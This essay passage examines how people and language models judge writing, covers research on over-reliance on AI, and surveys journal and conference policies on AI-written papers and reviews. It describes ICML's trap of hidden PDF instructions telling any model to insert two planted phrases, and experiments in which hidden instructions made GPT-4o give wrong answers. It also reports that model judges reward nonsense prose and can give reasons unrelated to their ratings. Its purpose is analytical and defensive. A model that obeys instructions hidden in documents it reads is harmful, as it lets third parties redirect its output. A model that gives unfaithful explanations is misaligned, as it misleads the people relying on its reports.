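The critics are probably right about most of the famous gap. But their argument is about how people rate themselves, while editors and examiners rate other people. Regression doesn't explain why the weak students were worse at ranking five classmates' tests. McIntosh and Della Sala themselves expect that the poorest performers may often be the least able to tell their successes from their failures.

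Dunning's most useful example for writing is about compound interest. If you invest £100 at 5% a year for 20 years, you end up with £265. People who think that interest adds the same amount every year confidently answer £200, while people with no theory are more aware that they don't know. A student who believes that long words make an essay sophisticated, like the students Warner taught, is also confident in a wrong theory. That student will use long words in an essay and admire them in a classmate's, and reading more essays may strengthen the belief.

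Some people judge their own work better after seeing it from the outside. Dunning mentions a class of 95 medical students learning CPR, of whom 36 failed. Three of the 36 realized this before watching a video of themselves, and 17 did afterwards. The other 19 still didn't.

### Whether practice trains the eye

In *To Give Is Better Than to Receive*, Lundstrom and Baker (2009) tested the link between judging and writing more directly, in an experiment with 91 students in nine writing classes at an English-language institute. For a term, some students reviewed anonymous papers but got no comments from classmates on their own work, while others learned to use classmates' comments but never reviewed anything. The reviewers improved more as writers, especially those who started with weaker English, and gained slightly more in areas such as organization than in grammar.

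Lundstrom and Baker's finding that practice in judging improves writing supports Warner's view that students benefit from giving feedback. It bears indirectly on the question here, because the writers believe that practice in writing improves judging. The two skills clearly share something, but the students became better writers partly by reading critically, so drafting isn't the only way to train what the skills have in common.

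The blind tests of AI fiction also suggest that training matters. Writers with MFA training agreed fairly well about which passage was better, while general readers hardly agreed at all, as one would expect if the writers had learned a common standard. Their agreement doesn't make that standard correct, since people who studied in similar programs may also have learned the same prejudices.

The agreement also doesn't show that writing is what trained them. MFA students write a lot, but they also spend years critiquing each other's drafts in workshops. A better test would compare them with critics and editors who read just as closely but don't write fiction. If the critics judged as well as the writers, that would show that discernment depends mostly on attentive reading.

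Many people can read a novel in a second language but can't write a good letter in it. They can notice an awkward sentence, but often can't say how to fix it. That is a limitation in a peer reviewer, whose job includes helping the author fix problems.

### Models as judges

An editor choosing a reviewer can look at what the person has written, because people who write good papers have usually had a lot of practice reading them. Models don't acquire their abilities that way, so an editor may learn very little about a model's judgment from the quality of its prose, and has to test that judgment directly. The AI reviewers in the *Nature* study had never run an experiment, but scientists rated many of their criticisms as highly as those of the best human reviewer.

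In mathematics such a test is sometimes very easy. The Jacobian conjecture is about functions built from polynomials that turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches or shrinks the space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial function can reverse the first. A function with a constant nonzero determinant that sends two different inputs to the same output would refute this. A counterexample of this kind, found with the AI model Fable in 2026, refutes the conjecture in three dimensions and therefore in every higher dimension. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

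A model can achieve much more by trying repeatedly if its attempts can be checked reliably. A judge's false positives matter most when good attempts are rare, just as a detector's matter most when AI text is rare. If only one attempt in a million is good, a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of bad attempts will let through about 10,000 bad ones for every good one, whereas anything accepted by a judge that never makes this mistake is good. Mathematicians can check proofs reliably, so they can let a model try a million ideas and keep the one that works. A novelist would need a judge of prose that almost never made a mistake, and no such judge exists. The key at the bottom of the barrel proved Hume's wine tasters right, but nothing comparable can settle whether a paragraph is good.

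The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports that Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich has shown how badly a model can judge style. He started with three plain sentences about a man who sees a surveillance camera while walking down a street in the rain, then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words about the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon. He repeatedly asked OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to rate the literary quality of each version out of 10.

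The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on. They gave a high rating to one of the most extreme versions, which includes the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". When Heilig added nonsense to arguments, the models rated some higher and others lower. Since companies use models to judge other models' output during development, he thinks one model's bad taste could pass to the next.

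Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. GPT later began calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspects that somebody at OpenAI taught it to recognize them. If so, the company fixed its models' response to a few phrases without necessarily making the models better at judging writing in general.

Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge, told AFP that people may not be so different from language models. He has a point, since in 1996 the cultural studies journal *Social Text* published an article on quantum gravity that the physicist Alan Sokal had deliberately filled with nonsense. Heilig's ratings can't show whether human readers would have done better. Reading the same sentences to a few hundred people would be a cheap way to find out. But Sokal fooled one set of editors once, while an author who learned what a widely used model rated highly could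 fool it at every journal that relied on it. Shevlin calls processes with little human oversight "ripe for exploitation" and cites journals that use models to review submissions as an example.

Models can find some of the expressions that experts consider original. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compared five leading models with experts who had marked the original expressions in a set of passages. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's choices that the experts also marked with the share of the experts' choices that the model found. GPT-5 scored about 41 out of 100 after seeing a few examples, while random marking scored about 10. If GPT-5 marked as many expressions as the experts did, about four in ten of its choices matched theirs. An editor couldn't rely on GPT-5 alone to judge originality.

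Models also have weaknesses as judges that have little to do with taste. *What is Good?* (2026), which examines how a model judges literature, lists earlier findings that models are swayed by the order in which they see two texts, by length, and by whether they wrote one of the texts. A model may also recognize a famous text, so a high rating for the opening of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, one of the passages tested, could reflect the novel's reputation. Asking the model to explain its rating wouldn't reliably show whether it did, because models sometimes give plausible reasons that had nothing to do with their answer.

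The most worrying observation for academic writing comes from an informal test. In *What is good writing?*, the blogger jonasmoman had several Gemini and Claude models score essays for an imaginary contest. The models gave high scores to simple ideas dressed up in formal notation and marked down dense analytical essays for their plain language. A difficult argument usually needs plain language, so authors who wrote to please these judges would make their papers harder to follow. The test had no count of scores and no panel of human judges, but the pattern fits Heilig's results and the university marking study, in which models favored complex sentences. The blogger also suspects that people share the models' preference for poetic prose.

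A critic's first impression of the stories in an AI fiction contest was that they were "not especially good", but ChatGPT rated them very highly, according to The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*. Mollick says that models' poor judgment of their own work also holds back their writing, according to a summary of his remark in Blockchain.News' *LLMs Struggle at Writing Quality* (2026).

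### Whether judges who rely on AI get worse

If models misjudge prose in ways that people can detect, journals and universities need people who will catch those errors. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested how readily people overrule a model that is wrong. Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. Using a calculator doesn't count, because the person is still in charge of the reasoning.

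In the first of three experiments, 359 people attempted seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example of such a puzzle, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Two thirds of the participants could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

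People without AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when the AI was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles and followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. They were also more confident than people working alone (77% versus 65%), although the AI was wrong about half the time.

The 79.8% figure overstates how gullible people were. On puzzles where the AI was wrong, people consulted it and followed its answer about 42% of the time (0.528 × 0.798), but access to it lowered their accuracy by only 14 points. In roughly two thirds of these cases, they would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway, often with the same tempting answer. Trusting a chatbot that usually gets such puzzles right isn't foolish either, and Shaw and Nave say deferring to a better system can be rational. Still, people would have done better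 on these puzzles without AI.

In their third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave tried to make some participants more careful by giving them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and telling them immediately whether they were right. These people rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they got when they consulted the AI, compared with 20.0% among people with no payment or feedback. Payment and feedback helped a lot, but people still followed most of the wrong answers. Peer reviewers are mostly unpaid and rarely find out whether a paper they praised turned out to be wrong.

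Each puzzle takes only a minute or two, so these experiments measure reliance at the time and can't show whether people lose a skill over months. The best evidence of such a loss comes from medicine. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced AI to help find growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these patients before the change and 22.4% after it. The two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure, so the decline may not be a loss of skill, but it is large enough to take seriously.

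There doesn't seem to be a comparable study of editors, reviewers or teachers who hand over their judging to a model, and The Transmitter found no direct evidence about scientists who hand over their writing. Researchers could test the effect on judging by randomly assigning new reviewers to work with or without a model for a year, then having all of them review manuscripts with planted errors without AI. Random assignment would matter because people who rely heavily on a model may have been weaker judges to begin with.

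In book VIII of the *Politics*, Aristotle says that children should learn to play music because it is hard, or impossible, to become a good judge of performance without having performed. Once they are older, they can stop playing and keep the judgment they gained. By the same reasoning, an editor who wrote for twenty years and now uses a model to draft might still judge writing well, particularly if the editor still reads manuscripts closely.

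The colonoscopy study doesn't contradict this, because those doctors had been getting help with the looking itself, rather than giving up a related activity that once trained them. The equivalent in publishing is a reviewer who asks a model to find a paper's faults and then edits the list, and so gets less practice at finding faults. A senior professor who does this has decades of judgment to draw on, but a graduate student may still be learning to tell a good paper from a bad one.

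## How journals, conferences and reviewers treat AI-written work

Only some venues forbid reviewers from asking a model to find a paper's faults. In May 2026 Fichtl and colleagues collected the rules for reviewers at 63 leading AI conferences and 48 high-impact medical journals.

| Rule on reviewers' use of AI | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
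| Partly allowed | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
| The venue runs its own AI reviews | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| No policy | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |

Conferences that partly allow AI in peer review mostly let reviewers use it to polish their language. Of the 18 medical journals that partly allow it, 15 forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript. Elsevier's reviewers may use AI to improve a report they have written themselves but may not share the manuscript with it, according to *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026).

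A journal can ban uploading manuscripts to outside AI tools to protect authors' unpublished work, without taking a position on the value of human writing. A reviewer could comply by using a model that runs on the journal's own computers. Other bans are based on the belief that authors are owed a person's judgment, and those are much harder to enforce.

### How ICML enforced its ban

Before its 2026 conference, ICML asked past reviewers about using language models in peer review. Of the 74 who answered one survey, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to be allowed some help. When asked as authors, about half said they would require a ban for their own papers. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes the two policies the organizers adopted in response. Policy A prohibited language models, while Policy B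 let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper.

Authors could insist on Policy A, but any of them who also reviewed for the conference had to be willing to follow it. The organizers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the trap the organizers then set. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. They added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the PDF and pasted in the model's answer would submit a review containing both phrases.

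With about 14 billion possible pairs, an honest reviewer would almost never produce the right one by chance. A person also checked every match. The organizers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging any of the reviews under Policy A. An ordinary detector with that error rate for each review would probably have flagged a few innocent reviewers at a conference of this size.

The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people. ICML deleted the reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had broken the rule in more than half of their reviews. Each submission had to name one of its authors as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 people had been named this way. ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers that had named them, about 2% of all submissions.

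The trap probably missed many other reviewers who used a model. As the first section noted, more than a fifth of survey respondents under the ban admitted using one. If half of ICML's roughly 17,000 reviewers were under Policy A, the trap caught about 6% of them. It couldn't catch someone who reworded the model's review or only asked the model to explain a theorem. The method was also public for almost the whole review period, and some models didn't follow the hidden instruction.

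ICML did enforce Policy A against the most careless offenders, so Baumann and colleagues go too far in calling the two-policy system impossible to enforce, though their claim is closer to the truth for Policy B. Agarwal and colleagues concede that they couldn't realistically check whether reviewers used tools that kept manuscripts private. They add that once a conference allows polishing, it can't use certain detectors to find violations, because permitted polishing can set them off. They still chose to allow polishing. About 70% of the reviewers surveyed said they were likely to polish their reviews with a model, and about 40% said that a ban on writing help would hamper them and might make them stop reviewing.

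The punishment also affected people who had done nothing wrong. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that a reviewer's misconduct can lead to the rejection of every paper they have co-authored, "regardless of the merit of the submission". At NeurIPS 2021's acceptance rate of 22.7%, about 113 of the 497 papers would have been accepted. Other authors lost reviews partway through the process, and area chairs had to look for replacements.

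Agarwal and colleagues argue that the reviewers broke a rule they had accepted, and that the submitting authors had asked for reviews written without AI. They say they did not judge the quality of the flagged reviews, and their justification would hold even if the AI reviews were better than the human ones.

### Punishing errors instead of AI use

ICLR 2026 allowed AI in both papers and reviews, provided people disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. It said it would desk-reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use. But it acted only on concrete evidence, so it mainly punished careless authors, and an author who hid heavy AI use but checked everything carefully was fairly safe.

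Reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could also have their own papers rejected. Authors who received such reviews had to document the faults and report them confidentially. This rule protects careful users of AI much better than ICML's ban does, but it works only when someone can identify a specific error. A paper full of vague, empty sentences, like the one Hullman spent an hour and a half on, may not contain one.

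### A journal for authors' own words

Few journals ban authors from using AI. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found that 27 of 5,114 leading journals did so in January 2025. Another 3,556 allowed it with disclosure, and 1,529 had no identifiable policy.

The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* comes close to banning AI-written work. Its October 2026 policy describes philosophy as "conducted by persons, for persons" and as aiming at understanding rather than just producing truths (BJPS (2026)). The policy strongly discourages authors from using AI to produce arguments, examples or summaries of other people's work. It also discourages them from using AI to make a paper more readable, because the journal's editors and referees generally prefer the author's own phrasing. The more AI has influenced a paper, the more likely the editors are to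 desk-reject it, but they set no numerical limit.

The editors have few ways to detect AI use. To protect authors' confidentiality, the journal forbids editors and referees from putting manuscripts into any AI system, including the detector Pangram. They must rely on their own reading and on the author's declaration, which must include the exact prompts for any use more complex than translation. An author who declares such use therefore gives the editor a reason to reject the paper, while one who hides it risks retraction only if someone finds out.

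Suppose declaring AI use lowers a paper's chance of acceptance by 5 percentage points, and a retraction would hurt an author as much as two acceptances would help. A purely self-interested author would then hide AI use unless the chance of getting caught was above 2.5%. Many authors would declare it anyway, but a strict rule without a detector burdens them most.

Philosophy journals publish some AI text. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, ran the detector MELD on 11,954 papers published since 2021. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) describes the 12% as papers involving some AI assistance, and notes that the figure depends on the detector and the threshold. Some of those authors had permission to use AI, so the figure doesn't measure rule-breaking. It suggests that editors either miss a lot of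 AI text or don't mind it.

*Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that some journals were still drafting their policies when AI submissions arrived in large numbers. *Philosophy & Public Affairs* took the opposite approach to BJPS and, in August 2026, knowingly published an article written mostly by AI, hoping to start a debate about what scholarship is (Linacre, 2026, *Philosophically speaking*).

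### Disclosure that hardly anyone makes

The usual compromise is to accept AI writing but have authors disclose it. Leung (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, says authors should report an AI tool in the methods section as rigorously as any other research instrument. The *American Journal of Political Science* requires authors to disclose any AI used in the research or the manuscript, both in the paper and in a questionnaire at submission (Reiter and Berinsky, 2026, *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors*). The JAMA Network's medical journals combine disclosure with bans on certain uses, and in August 2026 they added reasons for the bans, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026).

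Some publishers are relaxing their limits on AI use. The American Physical Society used to allow AI only for polishing, condensing and light editing. Knowledgespeak reports that the society now accepts wider use if authors disclose it and explain how they verified the results.

Authors mostly ignore requirements to disclose AI use. In a study later published in *PNAS*, He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed using AI to help with the writing.

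| Papers | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|
| Published papers, all fields, since 2023 | 0.1% (76 of 75,172) |
| Published research articles in medical education | 2.5% (51 of 2,046) |
| Manuscripts submitted to 49 BMJ journals | 5.7% of 25,114 |

The second row comes from *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, and the third from Enago, a company that sells editing services to authors. The rows cover different fields and dates, so they aren't strictly comparable. He and Bu searched only the methods and acknowledgments sections, so they would have missed anything authors told the editor on a form or in a cover letter. Their 0.1% is therefore better evidence of how often authors disclose AI use to readers than of how often they disclose it to editors.

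Disclosure of AI use had also risen, from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025. He and Bu estimated that AI use was still about 40 times as common as disclosure at that point. But they couldn't tell polished text from generated text, and some journals don't require authors to disclose polishing, so not every author who failed to disclose AI use broke a rule.

Having a policy seems to have made little difference. AI text increased at about the same rate in journals with and without one. Disclosure rules aren't meant to stop people using AI, so this is less of a failure than the study's title implies. The disclosure figures are more telling. Two thirds of the papers with a disclosure appeared in journals with a policy, when about 70% of all the journals had one. Authors may have been no more likely to disclose where the journal asked them to, though 76 papers are too few to be sure. He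 and Bu also note that some policies may have been too recent to show an effect.

Fear is one likely reason so few authors declare AI use. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) emphasizes authors' worry about how editors and reviewers will react, although the study didn't test this. In The Philosophers' Cocoon's *How reviewers think about (journal-permitted and) declared AI usage* (2025), an author was anxious about having to declare any AI use in a submission, even though the journal permitted such use. The obstetrician Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, writes that authors can also worry about *not* using AI, since editors may wonder why they left important results in awkward English.

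The rules are also hard to follow. Matsubara notes that many journals require disclosure when AI helps to "revise" or "edit" a text but not when it checks the grammar. A model asked to fix the grammar may well revise the text too. According to the manuscript-checking company Manusights, the journal *PLOS ONE* likewise exempts language improvements but not AI used to revise content. On December 2, 2026, its sister journal *PLOS Medicine* published an editorial, *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (Routledge, 2026), to clarify the publisher's updated rules on AI use and disclosure. Springer Nature, by contrast, replaced its exemption for polishing with three tiers of risk in August and recommended disclosure even for low-risk language help, according to *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act* (Blake, 2026).

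Even authors who try to disclose their AI use don't always give editors usable statements. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* reports interviews with editors of journals on training health professionals. One editor called the disclosures "a little messy". Another suggested that authors disclose AI use in the methods section but had yet to see a disclosure there. Some editors do nothing even when they know a disclosure is missing, as Munger found when he complained to three journals.

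### What a label costs the person who accepts it

Since October 2026, PREreview, a site where researchers publish reviews of preprints, has shown an "AI-supported review" label near the top of a review if the reviewer declared using AI for ideas or structure. The site also puts these reviews in the public domain and leaves them off the reviewer's ORCID record, the public list of a researcher's work. In *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, Sansing (2026) says readers should know whether a person or a machine wrote a review "regardless of the quality of the review".

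PREreview doesn't require reviewers to declare AI use for grammar checks or for occasionally polishing a few sentences, because it doesn't want a label to prejudice readers against people writing in a second language. But reviewers who use AI to clean up or translate the language across all their reviews must declare it. PREreview suggests they write in another language instead, but this doesn't help if the paper's authors can't read that language.

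The site also applied the label to older reviews whose writers had already declared AI use, and it added an optional box for explaining how they used it (Sansing (2026), in *PREreview platform news, 30 October 2026*). Labelling older reviews this way marks reviewers who were honest about their AI use but not those who hid it. The box is probably the more useful change, because a reviewer who asked a model to check one equation could get the same label as one who asked it for most of the criticisms, and readers need an explanation to tell them apart.

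### Score limits, bad prose and refusals

A limit on the AI score doesn't depend on authors' honesty. But it is based on the assumption that more AI wording means the author contributed less, so it would burden authors who only had a model refine their English. Someone who had no ideas of their own but had access to the same detector could keep rewording a paper until it passed. According to Blake, the US Office of Research Integrity said in August 2026 that a detector's result shouldn't be the sole basis for a finding of misconduct. A desk rejection isn't a finding of misconduct, so a journal could still impose a limit, but the rejected author would have much the same reason to object.

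Munger's alternative is to reject papers for bad prose, regardless of whether a human wrote them. This requires neither AI detection nor disclosure, but it can't stop well-written papers that lack substance, and it encourages authors with weak English to use the tools that other journals discourage. Baumann and colleagues point out that authors can have a model rewrite a whole paper without breaking any current conference policy, and can openly disclose that they used AI for the writing.

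Individual reviewers can decline papers that look AI-written, as Hullman and Siddiq invite them to do in their commitment. This lets volunteers protect their time without waiting for a journal to act, but it moves the work to other people. If an editor needs three reviewers and 30% of those invited accept, ten invitations are enough on average. If a third of those who would accept refuse papers that look AI-written, the editor needs to send 15 for such a paper.

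Refusals also change who reviews the paper. The people most bothered by AI prose drop out, and those who remain are more tolerant of it or less likely to notice it. An AI-written paper that finds three reviewers could therefore get a friendlier panel. A reviewer who tells the editor why they refused reduces this risk, because the editor then knows what the remaining reviewers may have overlooked.

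### How much weight human authorship should get

Some editors count AI text against a paper because they want papers written by people. Others do it because AI-written papers are weaker on average. Editors who treat AI text as a sign of low quality should ignore it once they are sure that a particular paper is good, but editors who prefer human writing would still count it against the paper.

The earlier formula for weighting noisy reviews shows how much AI writing should count as a clue to a paper's quality. Suppose heavily AI-written papers are one point worse on average on a ten-point scale. After three reviews that correlate with each other at 0.5, the editor should subtract about 0.25 points from an AI-written paper's estimated quality. If the reviews are as noisy as ICLR's first-round ratings, the editor should subtract 0.59 points. An editor who simply prefers human papers by one point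 would subtract the full point however reliable the reviews were.

Even the smaller deduction may unfairly penalize careful authors for the work of careless ones. The comparison of papers by the same author at *Organization Science* suggested that the clue mostly reflects who tends to use AI heavily.

An editor can reduce that unfairness by checking something other than the wording. Suppose a detector flags 100 papers, 40 by careful authors and 60 by careless ones, and that half of the careful authors' papers and a tenth of the careless authors' papers are publishable. Rejecting all 100 would lose 26 publishable papers, 20 of them by careful authors. Suppose the editor instead checks a few references and asks for the data, and 90% of the careful authors pass but only 30% of the careless ones do. That leaves 54 papers, including about 20 of the 26 publishable ones, so the publishable share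 rises from 26% to 37%. These numbers are invented, but any check that careful authors pass more often will help, and it gives honest authors a way to overcome the flag.

A preference for human writing as such is harder to test, but it can be reasonable. Chess tournaments ban computers even though computers play better, because people want to see what other people can do. A philosophy journal that exists to cultivate understanding can reasonably want its authors to do the thinking, and PREreview can reasonably want to reward people for reviewing, since, as Sansing says, an author who wants an AI review can prompt a model for one. The case for human writing is much weaker for a clinical trial, because patients need the result to be right and have little reason to care who described it.

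It also supports limiting AI's role in the thinking much more strongly than limiting its role in the wording. A philosopher who works out an argument in German and has a model translate it has still done the philosophy. BJPS seems to accept this, since its sample declaration covers such a translation, but it also discourages authors from using AI to make their English more readable. That part of the policy protects editors' taste in prose and mostly burdens authors who find English hardest.

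The University Press Charter, announced in November 2026, also concerns judgment more than wording. It commits publishers to "keeping human judgment at the center of AI" and to putting quality above volume, according to the Society for Scholarly Publishing's *University Presses Unite as AI and Financial Pressures Threaten Scholarly Publishing* (2026). Seven presses founded it, led by Cambridge and Bristol, and AUPresses (2026), the association that hosts it, counts 138 signatories in 31 countries. The founders invite signatories to show what they have done to keep these commitments. But a publisher could reasonably claim to keep human judgment at the center whether it bans AI text or accepts it from authors who can explain their work.

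A journal that values human wording for its own sake could favor it when reviewers consider two papers equally good. Using AI would then count against a careful author only in the closest decisions. The journal would have to announce the rule and would still depend on authors to disclose AI use, but a small, known penalty should give them less reason to hide it than the threat of desk rejection does.
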